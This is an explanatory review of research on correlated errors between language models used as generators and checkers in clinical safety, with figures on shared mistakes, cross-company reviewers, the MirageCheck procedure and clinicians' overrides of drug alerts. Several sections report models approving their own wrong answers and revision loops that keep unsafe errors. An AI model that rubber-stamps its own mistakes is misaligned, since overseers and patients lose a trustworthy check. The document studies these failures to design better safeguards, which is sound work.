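The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 350 LLMs. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

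A checker is more likely to miss an error it would have made itself, whereas one that would have made a different error may still object. If the generator wrongly picks naproxen and the checker would have picked an unsuitable opioid, the disagreement at least draws attention to the prescription.

Shared origins can explain some of the overlap. When two Llama models from Meta, one based on the other, both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. But the figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, and Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a link between those two models.

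More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. On HELM, being from the same company raised two models' matching rate by 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in just one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. On the other leaderboard, being from the same company raised the rate by 6.6 points.

The 60% figure measures how often two models match when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not a value for *r*. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so even two models with entirely separate training would match more often than if they chose at random.

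Two newer papers measure the correlation directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven model families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

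Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the nine were worth, using

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where *k* is the number of models and *r* the average correlation. For nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Human annotators did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of items.

Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so some of the correlation in errors may come from models interpreting the task differently than people do. The models labelled far too many pairs as contradictions, which could be because they all interpret sentences strictly. That would matter less for contraindications, because a drug's effect on the patient doesn't depend on how most people read a sentence.

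*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested stronger models from three companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models judged which of two responses to a prompt was better and were right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

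If these correlations applied to the generator and checker in the earlier calculation, the checker would miss 451 unsafe recommendations in 10,000 at Kohli's correlation of 0.39 and 604 at Hossain and colleagues' 0.56. Neither task involved medicine, so these figures indicate only the rough scale.

### Medical questions

Models from different companies share medical errors too. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical exam questions to twelve models from six companies. All twelve missed the same 107 questions (3.5%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been practically zero. A majority vote of the twelve scored 88.0%, compared with 88.3% for the best single model.

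The count of 107 may include questions with a faulty answer key, because strong models that answer such a question correctly would all be marked wrong. This problem affects every study that measures shared errors against a fixed key. Faulty keys could make models look more alike than they are, though they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The most dangerous errors may also be the ones that models share most. Wind and colleagues had radiologists mark which wrong answers could lead to serious harm. Without reference material, the 34 models made such errors in 12.0% of cases on average, but on each of the 15 riskiest questions, between 18 and 33 models (52.9% to 97.1%) chose a dangerous answer. These 15 were picked from 200 questions after the results were in, so they show that harmful errors cluster, but not how often a new question would lead most models to a dangerous answer.

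Wind and colleagues also combined models in groups of three. Without reference material, all three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. When every model received the same passages from a radiology website, this rose to 6.5%, even though the average accuracy of the 34 models improved from 73.5% to 76.0%. The increase in unanimous errors is only about one question in 200 and may be chance, but it suggests that a shared source can improve individual models without making their remaining errors more independent.

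### When a model checks its own answers

The clearest evidence on self-checking comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six image-reading models on five sets of questions about medical images, including scans and pathology slides. Each model answered the questions and then, in a new conversation, judged whether its answers were right. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

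A checker that accepts nearly everything would produce a similar figure without favouring its own work. To separate leniency from self-preference, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. In analysing the 122,364 verdicts, they adjusted for how lenient each checker was overall and how convincing each generator's errors were to the checkers as a group. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the checker had written it.

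Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 8.53 doesn't mean that a model accepts 8.53 times as many of its own errors. Suppose a checker accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers. Its odds of accepting one are 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 8.53 gives odds of 12.8 for its own wrong answers, which means it would accept 12.8/13.8, or 93%, of them. With the smallest ratio, 2.32, it would accept 78%.

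The 60% starting point is invented, and the percentage gap depends heavily on it. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, MedGemma, which had the 8.53 odds ratio, accepted its own wrong answers 13 percentage points more often than those of other models. Gemma 4 had a lower odds ratio (5.38) but a larger gap of 36 points.

That smaller test also helps separate shared blind spots from a preference for familiar output. All six models also favoured their own correct answers, by 5 to 14 points, which suggests some general preference. But the preference was on average 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), so familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain the results. The test was too small to establish this difference for each model.

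Jin and colleagues then tested whether the models were mainly going along with the answer in front of them. When a model solved the question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of the cases where it had been wrong. In a stricter count, only about 8% of the new answers were correct. Since hiding the first answer helped so little, the models seem to have misread the image the same way twice.

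The consequences were worse when the verdicts guided revisions. After five rounds of a model checking and revising its own work, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the question set, were still wrong and approved by the checker. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. A revision loop that uses one LLM to both generate and check drug recommendations could fail in the same way, since it would keep returning to a recommendation it had already judged safe.

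These small open-weight models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and only about 41% of their initial answers were right. They had no other source to consult, whereas a drug checker can look up a label or a test result. The 71.0% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many contraindications a current frontier model would miss. The tendency to repeat an error is more likely to carry over, but nobody has tested it in the same way on drug recommendations.

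### Does it help if another company made the checker?

It seems to help in some tasks and not in others. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a statistical model from the physics of magnets to describe how LLMs vote on yes-or-no questions. The model gives each LLM its own tendency to vote yes and each pair of LLMs a coupling. A positive coupling means that the two vote together more often than the correct answer and the other LLMs' votes would explain.

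A conference poster on the same work, also by Balasubramanian and colleagues, compares pairs from the same company with pairs from different companies. The table also includes the comparison from Hossain and colleagues, who measured the correlation between errors instead. Because the scales differ, the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Same company | Different companies |
|---|---|---|
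| Is a search result relevant? (coupling) | 0.40 to 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Is a comment toxic? (coupling) | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Is a summary accurate? (coupling) | 0.10 to 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Which response is better? (error correlation) | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Companies reuse training data and methods across their models, so it makes sense that models from the same company would vote alike. The poster describes couplings within a company as consistently higher than those between companies, but on summaries the DeepSeek pair's coupling was 0.098, compared with 0.111 between companies. For relevance, the difference was small for most companies. Hossain and colleagues found essentially no difference between Google's Gemini models and models from competing companies.

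One explanation for these mixed results is that strong models resemble one another, whoever makes them. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, pairs of leading models had highly correlated errors, but the correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adjusting for which items were difficult for the small models barely changed the correlation among the leading ones. Hossain and colleagues didn't identify the cause, but they tested one possibility, a common method of training models on preferences. When they applied it to three small models, the correlation fell slightly instead of rising.

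### A test that found no family preference

After accounting for the type of fault, Ghafouri found no sign that checkers favour their own model family. Before this adjustment, the LLMs caught 10 percentage points fewer planted faults when an agent from their own family had done the work (95% confidence interval 5 to 15 points).

A difference in the mix of faults can produce this result. Suppose a checker catches 95% of dose errors and 50% of misreported values, whichever model made them. If the runs from its own family contain 40 dose errors and 60 misreported values, it catches 68 of the 100. If the runs from another family contain 60 dose errors and 40 misreported values, it catches 77. The checker would appear to favour its own family by 9 points, even though it detects each type of fault equally well in both. These numbers are invented, but misreported values were the hardest faults to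 detect in the study.

The same problem could affect other comparisons. If a generator tends to make errors that are hard for every checker to detect, a checker from the same family will look biased when researchers compare only overall detection rates. Jin and colleagues reduced this risk by having all six models judge the same wrong answers.

Ghafouri's result is compatible with the medical image audit because the two studies tested different things. Ghafouri's software planted the faults. Since they didn't come from gaps in the generator's knowledge, there was no particular reason to expect a checker from the same family to make the same mistakes, and the test could detect only a preference for the family's style of work. Jin and colleagues used the models' own mistakes and compared a model with itself, which is a closer match than two models from the same family.

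The checkers also had different evidence. Those in Ghafouri's test could compare an order with data from the record system, while a model checking an image had to repeat the difficult part of the original task. Self-checking plausibly works much better when the check is a simple comparison, such as whether 28 is below 30, than when it requires making the same judgement again.

Errors can still be correlated when checkers show no family preference, because a checker can miss the same faults whichever family the generator comes from. Combining all six of Ghafouri's checkers, from three families, raised Δ only from 0.81 for the best single checker to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. The family test was exploratory, and only four of the six checkers shared a family with one of the two agents.

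Two models may miss the same contraindication because they had similar training or because it is hard to spot. The risk to the patient is the same in both cases, but the cause matters when a hospital chooses a checker. Using a checker from a different model family than the generator could reduce errors caused by similar training, but it would do little about contraindications that are hard for every family to spot.

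### How much of the evidence concerns contraindications?

None of these studies measured how often a generator recommends a contraindicated drug or test and a checker makes the same mistake. Ghafouri's study is the closest to a drug-ordering system, but its faults were planted, and most weren't contraindications. The exam and radiology questions involve medical knowledge, but the models answered them rather than checking another model's recommendation. The other correlations come from tasks involving general knowledge, sentence logic and judgements about text.

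How strongly a checker's errors correlate with a generator's probably depends on the type of contraindication. If a drug interaction is missing from most of the text that LLMs learn from, many models will miss it, and running the same model again won't help. Models may be less likely to share the error when an allergy is overlooked in a long record, as in RxEval. Some of these oversights may vary from run to run, as the NHS checker's verdicts did, which would give a second check a better chance of catching them. But if long records cause every model to overlook the same line, the errors would still be shared.

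A hospital could measure the correlation for its own system by running the generator on cases with known contraindications, then having the checker judge the unsafe option in every case, including those where the generator had avoided it. The hospital would estimate *p*, *q* and P(both) by counting the generator's errors, the checker's misses and the cases with both, then use the formula to calculate the correlation *r*. With error rates of 10%, a test of 1,000 cases would produce about 10 shared errors if the errors were independent and 55 if the correlation were 0.5, a difference that would be easy to detect. With error rates of 1%, the expected numbers of shared errors would fall to about 0.1 and 5, so the hospital would need several thousand cases for a useful estimate.

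## What makes a second check more independent?

A second check becomes more independent when it uses evidence the generator didn't have, or when it answers a narrower question than the generator did. Using a model from another company also helps, but part of the measured benefit may come from the second model being better rather than different. Having more models vote on the same record adds little, and no remedy removes every cause of shared error.

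| Remedy | Shared errors it can remove | Shared errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another company | Knowledge gaps and preferences peculiar to one model | Outdated knowledge that most models share; gaps in the record |
| A stronger model | Knowledge gaps and careless reading | Misleading documents that look sound; gaps in the record |
| Several models voting | Occasional slips by one model | Anything that most of the models get wrong |
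| New evidence | Errors that the new evidence contradicts | Errors in the new source |
| A different procedure | Going along with the generator's answer | Missing knowledge and missing facts |

### A model from another company

Wu and colleagues tested this remedy in NOHARM by having one model write advice and instructing others to revise it to reduce harm. In an earlier version of the paper, groups with more varied models from more companies tended to be safer, and groups of three scored 8.0 points higher than single models.

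The newest version no longer reports the 8.0-point result. It compares three arrangements: a model revising its own advice, a second model revising the first one's advice, and a group of models that answer separately before a final model combines their answers. Teams didn't always improve on the best single model, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. With the final model and team size held constant, reviewing another model's work beat self-review by 2.6 points on average, but the choice of final model mattered more.

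The 8.0-point difference is between three models and one, so it includes the benefit of any additional review. The 2.6-point difference is a better estimate of what independence adds, because it is between two kinds of second review. Neither figure measures how well reviewers catch contraindications. Most severe errors in NOHARM are omissions, and a reviewer can raise the score by adding missing advice without catching any unsafe drugs.

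Comparing a team of models with its average member also overstates the benefit of using a team. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) tested councils of models on eye cases. Leading models gave potentially harmful answers 22.5% of the time on average, and their council did so 12.5 percentage points less often. But GPT-5.2 alone gave such answers less often than a council of smaller, faster models, by 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.7). A hospital that can identify the best model may gain more by using it alone than by adding weaker models.

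*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more controlled test, though on software and documents, not medicine. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them in new sessions. The table compares pairs of reviews that used the same instructions.

| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
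|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two reviews by Claude. It beat two reviews by GPT-5.4 by only 4.1 points on the pieces where they could be compared, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was the better reviewer. The 57% also came from one of the luckier pairings, as mixed pairs found 45% to 57% across the repeated runs.

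The two models still tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, whereas independent reviewers with the same success rates would have found about 96. The correlation between the two models' misses was about 0.31, using the same formula as earlier for generators and checkers.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. The published totals work out to an average of 1.5 true findings and 3.8 false ones per review by another company's model, compared with 1.2 and 3.6 per review by Claude. Song counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as false, so some of the false findings may be real errors that Claude introduced itself.

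About 9% of the false findings from other companies' models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool from the generator's company didn't exist. A drug checker could make the same kind of mistake by objecting to a medicine that regulators approved after the checker's training ended.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest reviewer, found only 20% to 24% of the errors per review, fewer than Claude found in a new session (27%). A different model is therefore a poor choice if it is much weaker. Song also reanalysed an older public set of mistakes by LLMs from 2024 or earlier. In that set, mixed pairs caught only 0.5 points more errors than two reviews by the same model (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2).

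### A stronger model

A stronger checker should have fewer blind spots, which limits how many errors it can share with the generator. But in the radiology documentation study, Eminovic and colleagues found no detectable improvement when they replaced their small checker, Gemma 4 31B, with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

They replaced the small checker with the stronger model for two of the six agents, in a single run. The share of episodes with a high-severity error rose by 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.3 to +8.4). Adding the small checker to the rules had lowered the error rate by 3.5 points across all six agents (interval 0.7 to 6.3). The result is therefore compatible with the stronger model lowering the rate by a further 4.3 points, which would more than double the small checker's average benefit, but also with it raising the rate by 8.4 points.

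With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the stronger checker, the safeguards blocked 135 actions instead of 240. A similar share of the blocks were justified (28% compared with 32%), so there were about 38 justified blocks instead of 76. Some of this difference may come from agents repeating the same mistake after a block, so it doesn't mean that the stronger model missed half the errors.

One of the two agents was Gemma 4 31B, so the original checker had been reviewing its own model's work. The replacement checker was a stronger model from another company, but this agent's results showed no sign of a benefit either.

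Eminovic and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from misleading documents that looked well supported. If a transfer letter names the wrong side of the body and nothing else in it looks odd, a stronger checker may be just as likely to accept it. A stronger checker would probably help more with errors such as an overlooked allergy, where the record contains the right answer.

### More models

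Combining the six LLMs in Ghafouri's planted-error study raised paired discrimination only from 0.81 to about 0.85. Comparing the average LLM with the majority verdict on the three faults that were hardest for the LLMs helps explain why the gain was small.

| Planted fault | Caught by the average LLM | Caught by most LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Order reported as placed but never submitted | 80% | 90% |
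| Decision that contradicts a laboratory result | 78% | 85% |
| Reported value that contradicts the record | 49% | 35% |

Voting helps when most of the models are right, but when most of them miss the same fault, the majority outvotes the few that noticed it. For misreported values, a hospital would have done better to pick one of the six LLMs at random than to follow the vote.

Acting on a warning from any of the models would catch more faults, but it would also produce more false alarms. The six LLMs each flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs. If their false alarms were independent, at least one LLM would flag about 34% of correct runs. Even if the false alarms overlapped completely, the figure would be 14%.

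A third model added little in Song's study too. Gemini 2.5 Pro found only two planted errors that Claude and GPT-5.4 had both missed, raising the total found from 85 to 87 of 150. Money for extra models is probably better spent on a set of rules, since adding rules to the LLMs' majority verdict raised the detection rate in Ghafouri's study to 97%.

### Different evidence

A model can catch its own mistake if it has something new to compare the answer with. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes SEMPA, a system in which the same LLM drafts a list of medicines as the proposer and raises objections as the critic. The software supplies entries from DrugBank, a drug database, and a final layer of rules removes dangerous combinations.

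Their worked example is a 71-year-old man with heart failure, diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and an eGFR of 38. The proposer's first draft had 22 drugs, including metformin for his diabetes and ketorolac, a painkiller in the same class as naproxen. The critic objected to both because of his reduced kidney function, quoting the DrugBank entries. Two rounds later it recommended replacing warfarin with apixaban to reduce the risk of bleeding.

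When Jiang and colleagues removed the DrugBank entries, the critic no longer raised its kidney or warfarin objections. Its patient, instructions and underlying model were the same, so the entries seem to have made the difference. But the proposer apparently had access to the entries too and still chose metformin and ketorolac, so the instruction to look for faults probably also mattered.

This is only one patient, and the critic wasn't entirely right. It called metformin contraindicated, citing a database entry that sets the limit at an eGFR of 45. Elsewhere, the paper gives the limit as 30 and advises only against starting the drug at this man's eGFR, but he was already taking it at home. Stopping it was still defensible because he was acutely ill with low blood pressure. Even so, the example shows that a checker can repeat an overly strict rule from its source. If the generator uses the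 same database, both will make the same error.

In the published transcript, the critic also never mentions a risk in the first draft, which combined potassium chloride with lisinopril and spironolactone, two drugs that make the body retain potassium. The patient had poor kidney function and a potassium level already near the top of the normal range. The proposer eventually dropped the potassium chloride, but only while shortening the list.

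Results from 100 hospital patients also suggest that the database matters, although they measure agreement with doctors' prescriptions rather than safety. The score is the number of drugs on both the recommended and prescribed lists divided by the number on either. The LLM alone scored 0.15, the LLM with the database search scored 0.25, and the full system scored 0.32. A method called Reflexion, in which the LLM criticised its own work without the database search, scored 0.01. A score that low suggests a fault in the set-up, so it is weak evidence against self-criticism in general.

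The most useful new evidence for a contraindication checker is often a laboratory result or dispensing record taken directly from its source. A second LLM that reads only the generator's summary of the patient does not get this evidence, even if a different company built the model.

### A different procedure

Changing the question a model is asked can make it much better at checking, even with the same evidence. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, one LLM saw every step of an agent's work, including faults that left the final reply unchanged. Its paired discrimination on those faults was 0.69 when it was asked only whether the reply was right, and 1.00 when it was told to check each step.

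Instructions made much less difference in Ghafouri's study, which compared asking the LLM for an overall verdict on safety, asking it to check each step, and giving it a checklist. All three already directed the LLM to the agent's conduct, so there was less to gain.

In medical image tests by Jin and colleagues, models that started a case again usually repeated their mistakes, probably because the same part of the image was still difficult. This may be a problem for the common suggestion to hide the generator's answer, have the checker solve the case from scratch, and compare the two.

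The comparison then makes the wrong answer look confirmed. Jin and colleagues designed an alternative, MirageCheck, which asks the model to test one visible detail instead of solving the whole problem again. It applies only to answers that the model has already accepted, and it works in three steps:

1. **Contrast.** In a new session, the model answers the question without seeing the original answer. The software uses the difference between the two answers to write a neutral question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on.
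2. **Measure.** Another new session receives only the image and the neutral question, and records what it sees. It doesn't know either answer.
3. **Bind.** The model receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and decides which one the observation supports. The original answer stands only if it wins.

The second answer is used to identify what to look for and isn't counted as a vote. The table shows average results for six small models on five sets of medical image questions. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

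| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer directly | 73% | 16% |
| Solve the case again and compare | 90% | 5% |
| Describe the image, then judge the answer | 59% | 26% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% |

Solving the case again let through even more wrong answers than judging the answer directly. MirageCheck let through the fewest, but it also rejected more than a third of the right answers. Being stricter explains only part of its improvement, because the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and right answers also doubled, from 11 percentage points with direct judging to 22 with MirageCheck.

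The paper's abstract reports a 14.6-point drop in wrong answers accepted compared with the best competing method, but the averages in the table imply a drop of 19.4 points.

All three steps seem necessary. On a subset of pathology questions, the full method accepted 53% of wrong answers. Removing the Contrast step raised this to 72%, and removing either of the other two raised it to 69%. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the method was no better than direct judging at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both were close to guessing, probably because the model lacked the necessary knowledge, which a new procedure can't supply.

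MirageCheck also made revision loops safer, but the loops still barely improved accuracy. Over five rounds, direct judging accepted a wrong answer at some point in 88% of the cases that had started out wrong, compared with 43% for MirageCheck. Overall accuracy started at 41.2% and ended at 38.6% with direct judging and 41.3% with MirageCheck.

Jin and colleagues tested the method only on images, but a drug checker could follow the same steps. If the generator recommends naproxen for the 74-year-old woman and a second attempt suggests acetaminophen, the software would identify the facts that could decide between them, which are her kidney function and whether she takes a blood thinner. A new session, or an ordinary database query, would look up those two facts without being given the drug names. A rule could then compare her creatinine clearance of 28 with the limit of 30. If both attempts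 suggested naproxen, no disagreement would trigger the lookup, so the checker should look up those facts whenever a drug like naproxen is recommended.

### When the pacemaker is missing from the record

In the earlier hybrid checker example, an LLM found the woman's pacemaker in a letter. Suppose instead that she had it implanted at another hospital and it isn't in her record. The generator recommends an urgent MRI of her spine, with no precautions.

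Her record now looks exactly like that of a woman with the same illness and no pacemaker. A program that reads only the record can't tell the two women apart, so a model from another company, a stronger model, six models voting and MirageCheck would all fail here. DrugBank wouldn't help either, because the missing fact is about the patient.

A stronger model might notice an indirect clue to the pacemaker in the record, such as an old heart tracing described as "paced". If the record contains no such clue, the hospital needs another source of information.

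The simplest independent source is the patient. Someone can ask her whether she has a pacemaker or any other implant. A rule can't detect an unrecorded pacemaker, but it can make sure someone asks by holding every MRI order until the record contains a recent answer.

Asking patients could have a large benefit. In the earlier calculation, 5% of records lacked a vital fact, and 526 of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe and got past the checker. A checker that made no mistakes but read the same records would reduce that number only to 500. If the hospital instead kept the ordinary checker and asked patients, and this recovered the missing fact in 80% of those records, about 147 unsafe recommendations would get through. The 80% is invented, and the true figure would depend on the fact and on how staff asked.

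Patients can forget an implant, or be too ill or confused to answer. Relatives may know about it, and many patients carry a card that identifies the device. Staff can look for a scar and a small bulge below the collarbone, and a chest X-ray shows the pacemaker and its leads. The MRI is urgent because her legs are getting weaker, but an X-ray takes only minutes and needn't delay it for long. Whoever finds the pacemaker should enter it in her record, with the model if the card gives it, so that the radiologist can plan the scan and the next automated check includes the device.

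## Do clinicians act on the warnings, and do patients benefit?

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are contraindicated, and a checker has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The checker flags 18 of the 20 unsafe recommendations, along with 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of its 116 warnings, or about 16%, are correct.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share correct |
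|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 99% | 90% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 18 | 10 | 65% |

Improving specificity raises the share of correct warnings much more than improving sensitivity does, because 980 safe recommendations can set off false warnings and only 20 recommendations are unsafe. With the first checker, a clinician has to read more than five false warnings for every correct one.

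Clinicians override most warnings, often for good reasons. In a 2026 randomized trial of an LLM checker in Kenyan clinics, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the most serious alerts, and patients did not measurably benefit.

### Where the "49% to 96%" figure comes from

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention to warnings that comes from seeing too many unhelpful ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) describes it as a shift from thinking about each warning to responding by habit. Doctors at the University of Alabama at Birmingham gave a similar account in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). They often knew when a false alert was coming and chose a meaningless reason for overriding it,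 such as the default option.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that 5.1 million prescribed medicines set off 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Inpatient prescriptions produced more than three alerts per medicine. Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts, and in more than a third of cases the record contained no reason.

Papers on medical software often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers. It covers drug safety alerts in the ordering systems of that time, which predate LLMs. Van der Sijs and colleagues also note that overriding an alert may often be justified, but people tend to leave this out when they quote the numbers.

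Some papers also use the figure differently from its source. *Project Hermes* (2026), a paper on wearable health devices, applies it to drug interaction alerts, interruptive warnings and "other notifications", and credits it to a 2009 publication. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) goes further by assuming that override rates are close to false-alarm rates. It therefore concludes that its own alerts, 25% to 66% of which were correct, compare favourably with drug alerts.

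That assumption is unsafe because an override doesn't show whether the warning was wrong. Suppose a checker warns that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole will interact with the warfarin that the 74-year-old woman in the example takes. One doctor overrides the warning, halves the dose to account for her kidney function and books an early INR test. Another dismisses it without reading it. The warning was correct both times, but the software would log both responses as the same kind of override.

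Newer studies report similar override rates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

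### When is an override justified?

Researchers usually judge overrides by having pharmacists or doctors compare each one with the patient's chart and with written criteria. The table shows the lowest and highest results from the individual studies Poly and colleagues reviewed. Their abstract gives somewhat different ranges for some types.

| Type of warning | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
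| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate treatment | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older people | 14% to 57% |

Allergy and duplicate warnings therefore look like the best ones to cut back, while overrides of warnings about kidney function or age deserve more suspicion. But the hospitals differ so much that none should assume its overrides follow this pattern. In the two Saudi hospitals, for example, allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode inappropriately.

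The criteria for judging overrides also affect the results. The most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A reviewer who accepts "will monitor" as a good reason will approve many overrides, including some by clinicians who picked it from the list without thinking.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining 24,849, a high rate for this kind of warning. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2% of them appropriate.

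The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks including sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome (a dangerous reaction to some combinations of antidepressants and other drugs). Because the sample came from the clinicians who overrode warnings most often, it may overstate how often a typical clinician makes this mistake. In all five studies of drug injuries that Poly and colleagues found, inappropriate overrides were associated with more injuries. Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in risk.

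### Severity levels

One remedy is to interrupt clinicians only for serious problems and to make the most serious warnings impossible to ignore. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a rule-based checker with three levels at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024 the checker flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions, just under 5% of the total.

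| Level | What the doctor must do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The 96.9% is close to guaranteed, because the software doesn't let a doctor issue a prescription at the mandatory level without revising it. It measures how well the block works, not whether doctors agreed with it. The 54.2% is better evidence of persuasion, since doctors at that level could issue the prescription unrevised. Reminders had almost no effect.

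The levels also covered different kinds of problem, so moving a reminder up to the warning level wouldn't necessarily stop half of those prescriptions. Doctors withdrew 67.8% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug didn't match the diagnosis. A wrong dose has an obvious correction, whereas a mismatch may only mean that the doctor recorded the diagnosis badly.

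Tang and colleagues report that the share of acceptable prescriptions rose from 95.2% to 96.8%, but this measure used the same rules that blocked prescriptions. If a faulty rule blocked a good prescription, that counted as an improvement. A hospital that wants to use mandatory blocks for an LLM's recommendations would need to review the blocked ones independently of the rules.

An increase in warnings doesn't always make doctors pay less attention to them. In April 2024, pharmacists at the hospital revised the dose rule for a steroid nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. Flags for the spray's dose rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors withdrew 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason, and the overall share of prescriptions stopped also increased. That increase had largely faded by December, when the share was about what it would have been if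 the earlier trend had continued.

A pharmacist could also review a doctor's reason for keeping a flagged prescription, but had only 30 seconds before the software let it through. Pharmacists reviewed about 1% of flagged prescriptions. They disapproved of 220, and the doctors accepted 160 of those judgements.

Severity levels work only if the top level is rare. One hospital pharmacist told Biady and colleagues that seeing "Major" on every pop-up might make it seem less important. Clinicians in those interviews also asked for alerts with shorter text that include the patient's own test results, the likelihood of harm and a safe alternative. One described the frustration of switching drugs and getting the same alert again.

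### Removing warnings that don't help

At Masud and colleagues' hospital, clinicians overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts issued for 9,111 patients in 2023. They overrode 98.5% of the alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, so they don't seem to have been sorting serious warnings from trivial ones.

Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug named in the patient's allergy record. The rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded reaction to morphine. In 70% of alerts, the patient had already received the prescribed drug, and in 52% the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts.

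The lower figure is much safer to use than the upper one. In the 18% of alerts that separate them, the patient had received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose proves only that someone gave the drug, so the software should also check what happened to the patient afterwards. The figures are estimates from past records, and the hospital didn't switch any alerts off.

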